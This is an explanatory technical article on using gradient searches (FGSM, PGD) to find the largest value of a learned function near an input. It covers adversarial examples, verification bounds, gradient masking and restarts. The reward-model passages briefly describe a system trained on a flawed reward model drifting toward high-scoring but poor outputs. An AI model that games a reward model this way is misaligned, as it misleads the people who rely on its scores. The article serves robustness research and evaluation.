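# Searching for the largest value of a learned function near a point, and why gradient attacks can fall short of it

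## What is being maximised, and what a search can and cannot show

A learned value function is a trained function that returns one number for an input. The input may be an image, the state of a robot or a passage of text, and the number may measure how near a classifier is to a mistake or how much reward an agent can still expect. Engineers often want to know the largest value the function takes within a small distance of a given input, because a slight disturbance could carry the number past an important limit. Computing that value exactly is impractical for large networks, so they usually start near the input, follow the slope of the function uphill and keep the highest value they find. The function does reach that value, but its true maximum may be higher, and the search does not show by how much.

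The problem became prominent through image classification. *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91 per cent confidence. Adding a faint pattern of noise, scaled by 0.005, changes the label to "airliner", with 99 per cent confidence. An optimisation procedure computed the noise to raise the network's error, and random noise of the same size would be very unlikely to have the same effect. Such inputs are rare enough that a network can score well on an ordinary test, which averages over typical inputs, even when almost every image has one close to it.

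### Networks, gradients and losses

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, called biases, and applies a nonlinear function σ to each number in the result. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write this as z′ = σ(Wz + b). A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A network that uses only ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

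The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its slopes there, one for each input coordinate. If the gradient is nonzero, a small enough step along it raises the function, and a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers it. The gradient depends only on the function's behaviour very close to the point, so it doesn't show how the slopes change farther away.

A training loss measures how bad the network's outputs on the training data are. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a small step against it. A search near an input also computes gradients and takes small steps, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

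### The maximum over a ball

V is the learned value function, x is the given input and δ is a displacement from x. The norm ball is the set of all inputs x+δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the displacement under a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, and its ball is a cube. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and its ball is round. The choice of norm matters because, with many coordinates, the ℓ∞ ball extends much further from x than the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so a corner of its ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is about 55ε from the centre in straight-line distance.

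The quantity sought is the true maximum

M(x) = max V(x+δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Several problems that look unrelated take this form once V has the right sign.

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, work with the margin, the smallest lead of the correct class over any other. Let V be the negative of the margin, that is, the best wrong score minus the correct one. If M is below 0, the classifier is right everywhere in the ball. (At exactly 0 there is a tie, which Zhou and colleagues count as a failure.)

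In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a critic is a network that estimates the future reward that follows an action in a given state. This estimate is called the Q-value. Here the danger is a low Q-value, so the function to maximise is V = −Q. If Q is 10 at the observed state and its lowest value in the ball is 3, then M = −3.

A reward model is a network trained, usually on human comparisons, to score the outputs of another model, and V is that score. A high value nearby is a concern because a system trained to raise the score will move towards it, whether or not the output there is good. Text is made of discrete words, so for a language model the ball has to lie in the space of vectors that represent the words.

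In control theory, a Lyapunov function W gives each state of a system an energy-like number that is positive everywhere except at the system's resting point. If W falls at every step, the system settles. When W is a network and F(x) is the state that follows x, the violation is V(x) = W(F(x)) − W(x), which should be negative everywhere except at the resting point.

In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) frame verification generally as a search for the largest violation of a property. If that violation is below zero, the property holds. The input set need not be a ball. For instance, to check that a network's output rises with each of its inputs, they use all inputs at least as large as x in every coordinate. They also prove that finding the global maximum is NP-hard in general, so the running time of every known method explodes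 in the worst case.

### A small example

Take one input coordinate, ε = 1, and

V(x+δ) = 0.5·max(0, δ) + 4·max(0, −δ − 0.75), for −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1.

This is a network with two ReLUs. One receives δ, the other receives −δ − 0.75, and the network adds their outputs with weights 0.5 and 4. Above δ = 0, only the first ReLU is active, and V rises to 0.5 at the right edge. Between −0.75 and 0, both ReLUs return zero, so V and its gradient are both zero. Below −0.75, only the second ReLU is active, and V rises eight times as steeply towards the left edge, where it reaches 1. The true maximum is therefore M = 1, at δ = −1. V exceeds 0.5 only where δ is below −0.875, which is one-sixteenth of the interval.

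### Values found and values proved

Let L be the searched maximum, the highest value that a search found. It is the value of V at some actual input in the ball, so L ≤ M. Let U be an upper bound, a number that someone has proved V does not exceed anywhere in the ball, so M ≤ U. Together,

L ≤ M ≤ U.

The shortfall is M − L, the amount by which the search underestimates the maximum. Computing it requires knowing M, but it is at most U − L.

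In the example, a search that climbs the gentle slope stops at the right edge with L = 0.5 and a shortfall of 0.5. The first term of V never exceeds 0.5 and the second never exceeds 1, so U = 1.5 is a valid upper bound. It is loose because no single δ makes both terms large at once.

Anyone can confirm L by running the network once on the input that the search found, but confirming U requires an argument about every input in the ball, most of which nobody will ever evaluate. According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the notes to Mądry and Kolter's tutorial, local gradient search gives a lower bound on the maximum, exact combinatorial optimisation gives the maximum itself, and convex relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler and more permissive problem, gives an upper bound. Papers on classifiers often minimise the margin instead, which reverses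 the bounds. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), for example, attacks supply the upper bounds and verifiers (programs that try to prove a property) supply the lower ones.

A failed search proves nothing about M, because L depends on the search as much as on V. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the worst loss in each ball, averaged over the data, minus the average loss that the attack achieves. This is the shortfall averaged over inputs, with the loss as V. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate, whose mistakes tend to cancel as the test set grows. Shortfalls can't cancel because they all have the same sign, so a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of a number that is too low. Stronger attacks shrink the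 gap but don't prove that it has closed. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, evaluate their models with AutoAttack, one of the most trusted attack suites, and still warn that its lower bounds may fall well short of the true robust error.

Zhou and colleagues built cases in which the answer is known in advance. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen points inside the ball while resisting attack elsewhere. They then discarded every case in which the chosen point had not become a counterexample (an input at which the property to be proved fails) or a stronger attack found one. This left 206 planted counterexamples. Their benchmark shows that a network can withstand a strong attack even when the ball contains a counterexample. Because they kept only cases in which the attack failed, it cannot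 show how often attacks miss counterexamples in ordinary networks.

### Limits, verdicts and soundness

In practice the question is usually whether V stays within some limit c, that is, whether M ≤ c. If L > c, the search has found an input that breaks the limit, and safety is refuted. If U ≤ c, the limit holds throughout the ball. If L ≤ c < U, the matter is open. With L = 0.5 and U = 1.5 from the example:

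| Limit c | Comparison | Verdict | Truth (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | L > c | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.8 | L ≤ c < U | Open | Unsafe, at δ = −1 |
| 1.2 | L ≤ c < U | Open | Safe |
| 1.6 | U ≤ c | Safe | Safe |

The two middle rows have the same evidence but opposite answers, and only a better search or a tighter bound can tell them apart. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents an exact verifier for inputs where attacks fail and bounds that take less compute are inconclusive. Under a time limit, it also leaves some of these inputs undecided.

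A method is sound if it never falsely claims that no input in the ball gives a value above the limit c. Declaring a point safe because U ≤ c is sound. A search that finds nothing above c may have missed a larger value, as happens in the example at c = 0.8, so declaring the point safe on that basis is unsound. A program that always answers "unknown" is also sound, so Liu and colleagues pair soundness with completeness, which requires that a method never answer "unknown" and never report a violation that does not exist.

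Papers differ on what makes a method "sound". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires both valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. Liu and colleagues require only that a result of "holds" be correct. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, does the same and explicitly allows a sound verifier to raise false alarms. These typically come from a loose upper bound U. A program that treats U as the maximum reports a violation whenever U > c, even if the true maximum does not exceed c. So even when a sound method reports "violated", the property is not refuted without an input that violates it.

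The annual competition for neural network verifiers applies this rule. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers generally do not know the right answer to a problem beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

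Rounding complicates even this check. Computers evaluate networks in finite precision, so an input very close to the limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers reran every submitted input in one fixed environment. An input that broke the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output still earned points, but it could not overturn another tool's proof.

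Proofs can also fail because of bugs. U ≥ M is proved for a method, so the number a program prints is guaranteed to satisfy it only if the program implements the method correctly. Zhou and colleagues recount that in the 2023 competition, the team behind Marabou, a well-known verifier, reported success on every instance of one benchmark, and no other entrant could produce a counterexample. The result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou and colleagues also exposed errors in three established verifiers, including Marabou, by planting counterexamples.

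### When the function itself is wrong

Whether a search finds the extreme values of V is a separate question from whether V is right about the world. The two kinds of error are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same accident. Suppose a critic puts the future reward at 10 or more throughout a ball, and the agent then earns 2. The critic was wrong, and computing the exact minimum over the ball would not have helped, since that minimum is also at least 10. Now suppose the critic correctly assigns 2 to one corner of the ball, but the search never gets there. More data may correct the critic in the first case, but it will not fix the search in the second.

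The reverse can happen with a reward model. A search may have zero shortfall and still return a nonsensical answer with a very high score. The reward model really does give the answer that score, but the score greatly overrates the answer's quality.

Uesato and colleagues keep ε small enough that the correct label does not change inside the ball, so any change in a classifier's label there is a real mistake. But harmful inputs may lie outside the ball. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a two-class example in which the measured risk is 0 within the ball and 1, the worst possible, over the full set of inputs that matter. A better search cannot close that gap, because M is the maximum over the ball only.

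V may also be a stand-in for the quantity of interest. Attacks often maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Suppose that on one input the correct class scores 1.0 and two others score 0.9 each. The classifier is right, with a probability of about 0.36 for the correct class and a loss of 1.03. On a second input, the correct class still scores 1.0 but the others score 1.1 and −10. The classifier is now wrong, but the probability of the correct class is higher, at about 0.48, and the loss is lower, at 0.74. If these were the only two inputs in the ball, a perfect maximiser of the loss would pick the correctly classified one. The negative margin is −0.1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, so maximising it would pick the misclassified one.

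## How to run a gradient search inside the ball

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest search computes one gradient and takes one step. Let g be the gradient of V at x, with entries g₁ to g_d. Very close to x, V is almost linear:

V(x+δ) ≈ V(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the largest sum comes from making each term as large as possible. That means δᵢ = ε where the slope is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. In short,

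δ = ε·sign(g),

and the linear approximation rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this rule as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

The rise grows with the number of coordinates, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. If the slopes have an average size of 1, changing each of an image's 3,072 coordinates by 0.01 raises the approximation by about 31. FGSM finds the true maximum when V is linear or an increasing function of a linear score, as in logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent on ordinary images to 99 per cent after FGSM changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

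FGSM exactly maximises the linear approximation of V, but when V is a neural network, the two may differ greatly at the edge of the ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) compared FGSM with a many-step search on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 92.7 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly. FGSM cut this to 27.5 per cent and the longer search to 0.8 per cent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns against using FGSM as the only attack, because FGSM's inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not to measure their robustness.

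### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. The name comes from minimisation, and here the search goes uphill. One run works as follows:

1. Choose a starting displacement δ in the ball and record V(x+δ) as the best value so far.
2. Compute the gradient g of V at x+δ.
3. Move δ a distance α, the step size, in the uphill direction.
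4. If δ has left the ball, replace it with the nearest point of the ball. This is the projection.
5. Evaluate V at the new point, and record the point and its value if the value is the best so far.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget of steps runs out, then return the best point and its value L.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the step and projection together are

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(g), −ε, ε),

where "clip" sets any coordinate above ε to ε and any coordinate below −ε to −ε. Under the ℓ2 norm the step is

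δ ← δ + α·g/‖g‖₂,

and if ‖δ‖₂ now exceeds ε, the projection shrinks the whole displacement to length ε by multiplying it by ε/‖δ‖₂. With ε = 0.1, for example, the ℓ∞ projection turns (0.13, −0.04) into (0.1, −0.04), while the ℓ2 projection turns it into about (0.096, −0.029). Images need one more clip, which keeps every pixel between black and white. This clip only moves pixels back towards their original values, so it can't push the point out of the ball.

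The ℓ∞ update uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason as FGSM. Among all moves that change no coordinate by more than α, α·sign(g) raises the linear approximation the most. The ℓ2 update keeps the gradient's proportions because α·g/‖g‖₂ is the best move of straight-line length α. Both rules discard the gradient's size, which can vary enormously between inputs, so a given α produces the same size of step at every input. Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose.

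*Introduction to Adversarial Examples* (2019), a set of lecture notes, points out that the sign update is, strictly speaking, a non-linear variant of PGD, although everyone calls both PGD. It adds that we usually can't prove anything about where the search converges, because V may have many separate peaks.

### The search on the small example

The example function from the previous section was V = 0.5·max(0, δ) + 4·max(0, −δ − 0.75), with ε = 1 and a true maximum of 1 at δ = −1. We use a step size of 0.25.

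A search that starts at δ = 0 never moves. The first ReLU has a crease there, where software normally sets its slope to zero, and the second ReLU is inactive. The computed gradient is therefore zero, so its sign is zero and the search ends with L = 0. At δ = 0.1, the slope is 0.5, and a search that starts there moves to 0.35, 0.6, 0.85 and then 1.1, which the projection brings back to 1. It ends with L = 0.5.

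If the search draws its starting point uniformly from the ball, there are three possible results:

| Start | Slope there | End point | L | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.75 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| −0.75 to 0 | 0 | the start | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A different step size or a longer run would not change these probabilities. On this function the outcome depends entirely on the starting point.

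### Choosing the objective and the starting point

For a critic, a reward model or a Lyapunov violation, the natural objective is V itself. For a classifier, a search for mistakes can maximize either the cross-entropy loss or the negative margin. The previous section showed that the input with the largest cross-entropy need not be misclassified. Cross-entropy can also stop the search from moving. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. The correct class has weight p − 1, where p is its probability, and each other class has a weight equal to its own probability. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, all these weights are close to zero. The sign update ignores the gradient's size, so a tiny gradient would still work, but computers round sufficiently tiny numbers to exactly zero, and the update is then zero too.

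Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network on which this happened in almost every coordinate. The attack worked once they divided all the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions. They also compared objectives on 43 networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger search. With the fixed-step setting that most often did best, the average was 54.84 per cent for cross-entropy and 50.42 per cent for the margin. They proposed a third objective, the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. It averaged 50.47 per cent, about the same as the plain margin, but had fewer severe failures on individual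 networks.

Cross-entropy sometimes works better than the margin. On a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, 40 steps on the cross-entropy left accuracy at 93.2 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent after 40 steps on a margin loss.

The search can start at the given input, δ = 0, or at a random point in the ball. Starting at the input needs no random numbers, so it is reproducible, but the gradient there may be a poor guide to the function nearby. According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a network trained against searches that always start at the data points can become nearly flat at those points while remaining steep close by. A random start avoids this problem, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends one.

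*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that random starts slow the search down, and studies successful attacks to find more productive starting directions. It also argues against giving every image the same number of steps, and gives the hardest images lower priority. That makes sense for breaking as many images as possible with a fixed amount of computation, but less sense for finding the maximum around one particular input, which may well be a hard one.

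### Step size, number of steps and momentum

The step size α and the number of steps together limit how far a search can travel. Crossing an ℓ∞ ball from one face to the opposite face requires moving 2ε in one coordinate. A later version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* sets α = 2.5ε/100 for 100 steps, so that the search can reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it. Many researchers use a larger step, α = ε/4. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses it on small images of clothing, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses it on three sets of photographs. The table compares these settings with two that Mądry and colleagues used, one on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-10.

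| Setting | Step size | Steps | Farthest a coordinate can travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2017 | ε/30 | 40 | 1.3ε |
| CIFAR-10, 2017 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| 100-step rule | ε/40 | 100 | 2.5ε |
| Clothing, 2026 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| Photographs, 2025 | ε/4 | 1,000 | 250ε |

In the first setting, a coordinate that starts at one face of the ball cannot reach the opposite face in a single run.

Large steps help the search explore the ball, while small steps help it refine a point it has already found. A step of 2ε sends every coordinate with a nonzero slope to one of two opposite faces, so the search jumps between corners of the cube. Croce and Hein tried ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. A step of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, but 2ε was best on some networks whose gradients were misleading. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019)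 tunes the step separately for each radius.

Momentum adds part of the previous move to the next one. In Croce and Hein's version, the new move is three-quarters of the ordinary projected step plus one-quarter of the last move, followed by another projection. If the gradient keeps reversing in some coordinate, successive moves in that coordinate partly cancel, while moves in a steady direction continue. AutoAttack's version of PGD also halves its step size when progress stalls.

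More steps help only until the value levels off. Durgule's searches levelled off before their twentieth step. Croce and Hein saw the loss flatten after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and runs with such small steps ended up no better. They therefore consider the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does not succeed more often. This test shows whether the runs have stopped improving, but a search can pass it without finding the largest value. In the small example, a run that has stopped at 0.5 stays there however many steps it takes.

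### Cycles, and when to stop

A run with a fixed step may never settle, even on a function with a single peak. Take two coordinates, ε = 1, α = 0.25 and

V = −(δ₁ − 2)² − (δ₂ − 0.1)².

This function peaks outside the ball, at (2, 0.1), and its maximum within the ℓ∞ ball is −1, at (1, 0.1). From (0, 0), PGD visits (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0.25), (1, 0), (1, 0.25) and (1, 0) again. Once the first coordinate reaches the face of the ball, projection returns it there after each step. The second coordinate keeps passing 0.1 because each step changes it by exactly 0.25. The run therefore alternates between two points with values −1.01 and −1.0225, and never reaches −1. A step half as large would still cycle, but between closer points, the better of which has a value of about −1.0006.

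Doldo and colleagues found that such cycles are common when the network resists a PGD attack on an image. All the cycles they saw were on the surface of the ball. Many had a length of two, and cycles of length four or more were more common on small photographs than on large ones. In plain PGD, the next point depends only on the current one, so a run that returns to an earlier point repeats the same sequence forever. With momentum, the run may not repeat, because the next move also depends on the previous one.

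To detect a cycle, Doldo and colleagues compute a hash of each displacement, a short fingerprint that takes far less memory than the displacement itself, and stop the run when a fingerprint recurs. They tested this on 12 networks built to resist attack, with up to 1,000 steps per image. On every network, the robust accuracy was identical with and without early stopping. The saving in steps varied:

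| Images | Networks | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 5 | 42% on one, 90–92% on four |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% on one, 95–96% on two |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 4 | under 2% on two, about 96% on two |

Running time fell by similar amounts on most of the networks. In the comparison, the ordinary search already stopped as soon as it fooled the network, so the savings come from the images on which it failed. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps.

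The saved steps can be used to search from new starting points. With a budget of 500 steps per image, Doldo and colleagues jumped to a random point whenever they detected a cycle. On the seven CIFAR networks they tested, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with stopping, and on two of them accuracy rose very slightly. Early stopping therefore saved a great deal of computation, and using the saved steps for restarts found few additional errors.

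### Restarts and the best point

A run should return the best point it visited, because the last one can be worse. In the cycling example, a run that stops after five steps ends at −1.0225, although it passed through −1.01 one step earlier. Short implementations often return the last point anyway, as the PGD code in *From adversarial examples to training robust models* does. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* checks for an error at every step of every restart.

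The same rule applies across restarts, separately for each input. Suppose one run fools a classifier on image A only and another on image B only. Each run alone gives an accuracy of 50 per cent on the two images, but taking the best result for each image gives 0 per cent, because the classifier can be fooled on both.

If a fraction p of starting points leads to the highest peak, then k independent restarts find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In the small example, p is 0.125, so five restarts find the maximum 49 per cent of the time, ten find it 74 per cent of the time, and it takes 23 to pass 95 per cent. Nobody knows p for a real network, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many restarts are enough.

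Restarts can make an attack much stronger. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered a network's accuracy only from 57.4 to 57.2 per cent. An outside evaluator then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and lowered it to 52.9 per cent, but used a subset of 1,000 images, so the sample may explain part of the difference. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that robust accuracy also falls with more restarts for two attacks that combine each gradient with earlier search directions.

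The best-known evidence on restarts once seemed to show that they gain little. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each, and ran it until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, so the runs had found many different peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find significantly higher peaks.

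This is good evidence that one more run of the same kind would end at about the same loss, but much weaker evidence about M. If 100,000 random starts all miss a higher peak, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to it, but the peak could still exist and be of any height. Such a small share is plausible in many dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a cube half as wide as the ball in every coordinate fills only about 10⁻²³⁶ of its volume. If PGD could reach the highest peak only from inside such a cube, no feasible number of random starts would find it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment did not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values.

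Their own results show that small differences between runs can matter too. On the MNIST network they had trained to resist attack, using 20 runs of 40 steps instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2 to 90.4 per cent. When an image is close to being misclassified, a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the predicted label.

The later version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes a larger failure on MNIST. Under the ℓ2 norm, PGD could not find misclassified images even at a radius of 4.5, where the changes are big enough to alter which digit a person would see. An attack that uses only the predicted label, and no gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile. The network's first layer had learned to compare pixels with a threshold, and Mądry and colleagues suspect that this left PGD without useful gradients.

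## Why a gradient search stops below the maximum

A gradient search can fall short because the shape of V traps it, because the gradient it computes is misleading, or because it climbs a different function from the one of interest. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with another.

### The shape of the function

A search that follows the slope stops wherever no small step leads higher. In the small example, V = 0.5·max(0, δ) + 4·max(0, −δ − 0.75), the right edge of the interval is such a point. V is 0.5 there and slightly lower just to the left. V is 1 at the left edge, but that has no effect on the slope at the right edge.

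Flat regions stop the search even sooner. The gradient of a ReLU network is the sum of the contributions of all paths from the input to the output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is active. If no path is active, the gradient is exactly zero. This is unlikely in a wide network. If each of 100 ReLUs in a layer were inactive half the time, independently of the others, the probability that all of them were inactive would be about 8 × 10⁻³¹. More often some are active, and the gradient leaves out what the inactive ones would contribute if they switched on. In the example, the slope at δ = 0.1 is 0.5, which doesn't reflect the much steeper climb beyond −0.75.

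Creases can trap a search even when V has a single peak. Take two coordinates, an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 1, and

V = δ₁ + δ₂ − 4|δ₁ − δ₂|.

V has a sharp ridge along the line δ₁ = δ₂, rising to M = 2 at the corner (1, 1). PGD starts at (0.5, 0.4), where V is 0.5, and uses a step size of 0.25. The gradient there is (−3, 5), so the sign update subtracts 0.25 from the first coordinate and adds 0.25 to the second. This takes the search across the ridge to (0.25, 0.65), where V is −0.7. The gradient is now (5, −3), so the next step returns to the starting point. The search alternates between these two points however long it runs, and returns L = 0.5. Each step leaves δ₁ + δ₂ at 0.9, so smaller steps could bring V closer to 0.9 but not above it, unless one landed exactly on the ridge line. An ℓ2 step, which keeps the gradient's proportions, would raise δ₁ + δ₂ by about a third of its length each time,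 so the search would slowly climb the ridge.

Restarts help with local maxima and flat regions if enough starting points lead to the highest peak. In the one-coordinate example, one-eighth of them do, and the chance that 35 restarts all miss it is less than 1 per cent. If there are ten coordinates and a start must fall in the right eighth of each, a single start succeeds with probability (1/8)¹⁰, or about 9 in 10 billion, and it takes about 740 million restarts to have an even chance of success.

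In many dimensions, the runs may also end at similar values that are all far below the maximum. Let V be the sum of 784 copies of the one-coordinate example, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. The sign update then searches each pixel separately, and each search ends at a value of 1, 0.5 or 0 with probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8. The total for a run averages 294, with a standard deviation of about 9. Nearly all of 100,000 runs would end between 250 and 340, but the maximum, M, is 784. The 100,000 runs per image by Mądry and colleagues also ended at closely grouped losses. Their networks may not resemble this sum, but the example shows that closely grouped results can all be far below the maximum.

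V is more rugged for some networks than for others. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) compared the gradients at a hundred random points around each of several test images. On CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attack, the gradients mostly lay along a few directions, as they would if the network were nearly linear there. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, they varied much more. A well-tuned attack with 50 restarts of 100 steps reduced that network's accuracy to 89.03 per cent, and 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps reduced it to 88.21 per cent. On the CIFAR-10 networks, extra restarts of ordinary PGD soon stopped lowering accuracy.

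### Gradients that mislead

A gradient search can also fall short when a model computes its outputs in a way that makes the gradient a poor guide to V, a problem called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that many published defences had appeared to withstand attack because of gradient masking. They traced it to components with no useful gradient, to randomness and to very long computations, and found a way around each.

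A component that rounds its input has no useful slope. Suppose V(x) = 2·r(x), where r rounds x to the nearest tenth. V jumps by 0.2 at regular intervals, and its slope is undefined at the jumps and zero everywhere else. Athalye and colleagues compute V with the rounding in place, but they compute the gradient as though r(x) were x. This gives a slope of 2, which points toward larger values of V. The same method works for other components if a smooth function approximates them well. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the search often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth substitute to compute V itself, and the attack became much weaker or failed.

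Some defences transform the input at random, for instance by resizing an image. V then varies between evaluations, and the goal is to maximise its average. Suppose the slope in some coordinate is 3 on half of the random draws and −1 on the other half. The average slope is 1, so the search should move up. But a sign update that uses one draw per step moves up half the time and down half the time, so on average it makes no progress. Averaging the gradient over enough draws gives a good estimate of the average slope, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. With ten draws per step, the update goes the wrong way only about 5 per cent of the time.

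A long computation can make the gradient too small or too large to use. If a defence passes the image through 50 stages and each halves the slope, the final gradient is about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size. If each stage doubles the slope, the gradient grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by searching over a different variable z. A function h turns z into an image that the stages leave unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through them.

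An ordinary logistic output layer can also stop a gradient search. Suppose a critic computes a raw score s and converts it to a Q-value between 0 and 1 using Q = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The slope of Q with respect to s is Q(1 − Q). Once s exceeds about 17, single-precision arithmetic rounds Q to exactly 1, so the computed slope is exactly 0. A search for low Q-values that starts at an input where s = 20 therefore never moves, even if s falls to −5 at a nearby input, where Q is less than 0.01. The search can minimise s instead, because Q rises whenever s does and both are therefore lowest at the same input.

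To find out how common masking was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. The papers claimed that these defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none proved it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The team's attacks cut accuracy to 9 per cent or less for six of these, and to zero for four of them. Some of the defences were meant to be combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. The seventh kept 55 per cent accuracy on MNIST. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training that did not appear to mask their gradients, and they kept 47 and 15 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

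Training can also cause gradient masking that nobody intended. Athalye and colleagues list some common symptoms, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a model without these symptoms may still be masking its gradients.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A recent experiment shows how much a search can miss when the gradient is small and keeps changing direction. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each training image, the network picked a label, half the time completely at random and otherwise according to its own probabilities. It received a reward of 1 if the label was right and 0 if wrong. Training took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for an ordinary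 supervised network of the same design.

On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the network trained by reinforcement learning was 88.5 per cent accurate and the supervised network was 90.7 per cent accurate. Zou and colleagues then ran 250 steps of PGD in an ℓ2 ball of radius 7, which reduced the supervised network's accuracy to 5 per cent but the other network's only to 56 per cent.

They explain the difference with a bound on how far a single run can raise its objective J. Let α be the step size, T the number of steps and g_t the gradient at step t. Assume that the gradient changes by at most S times the distance between any two points of the ball. Then

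J(x_T) − J(x₀) ≤ α(‖g₀‖ + … + ‖g_{T−1}‖) + ½·S·α²·T.

The proof bounds the increase in J at each step and sums these bounds. Projection never lengthens a step, so each step has length at most α. The linear approximation of J therefore rises by at most α‖g_t‖ at step t, and the change in the gradient during the step adds at most ½Sα².

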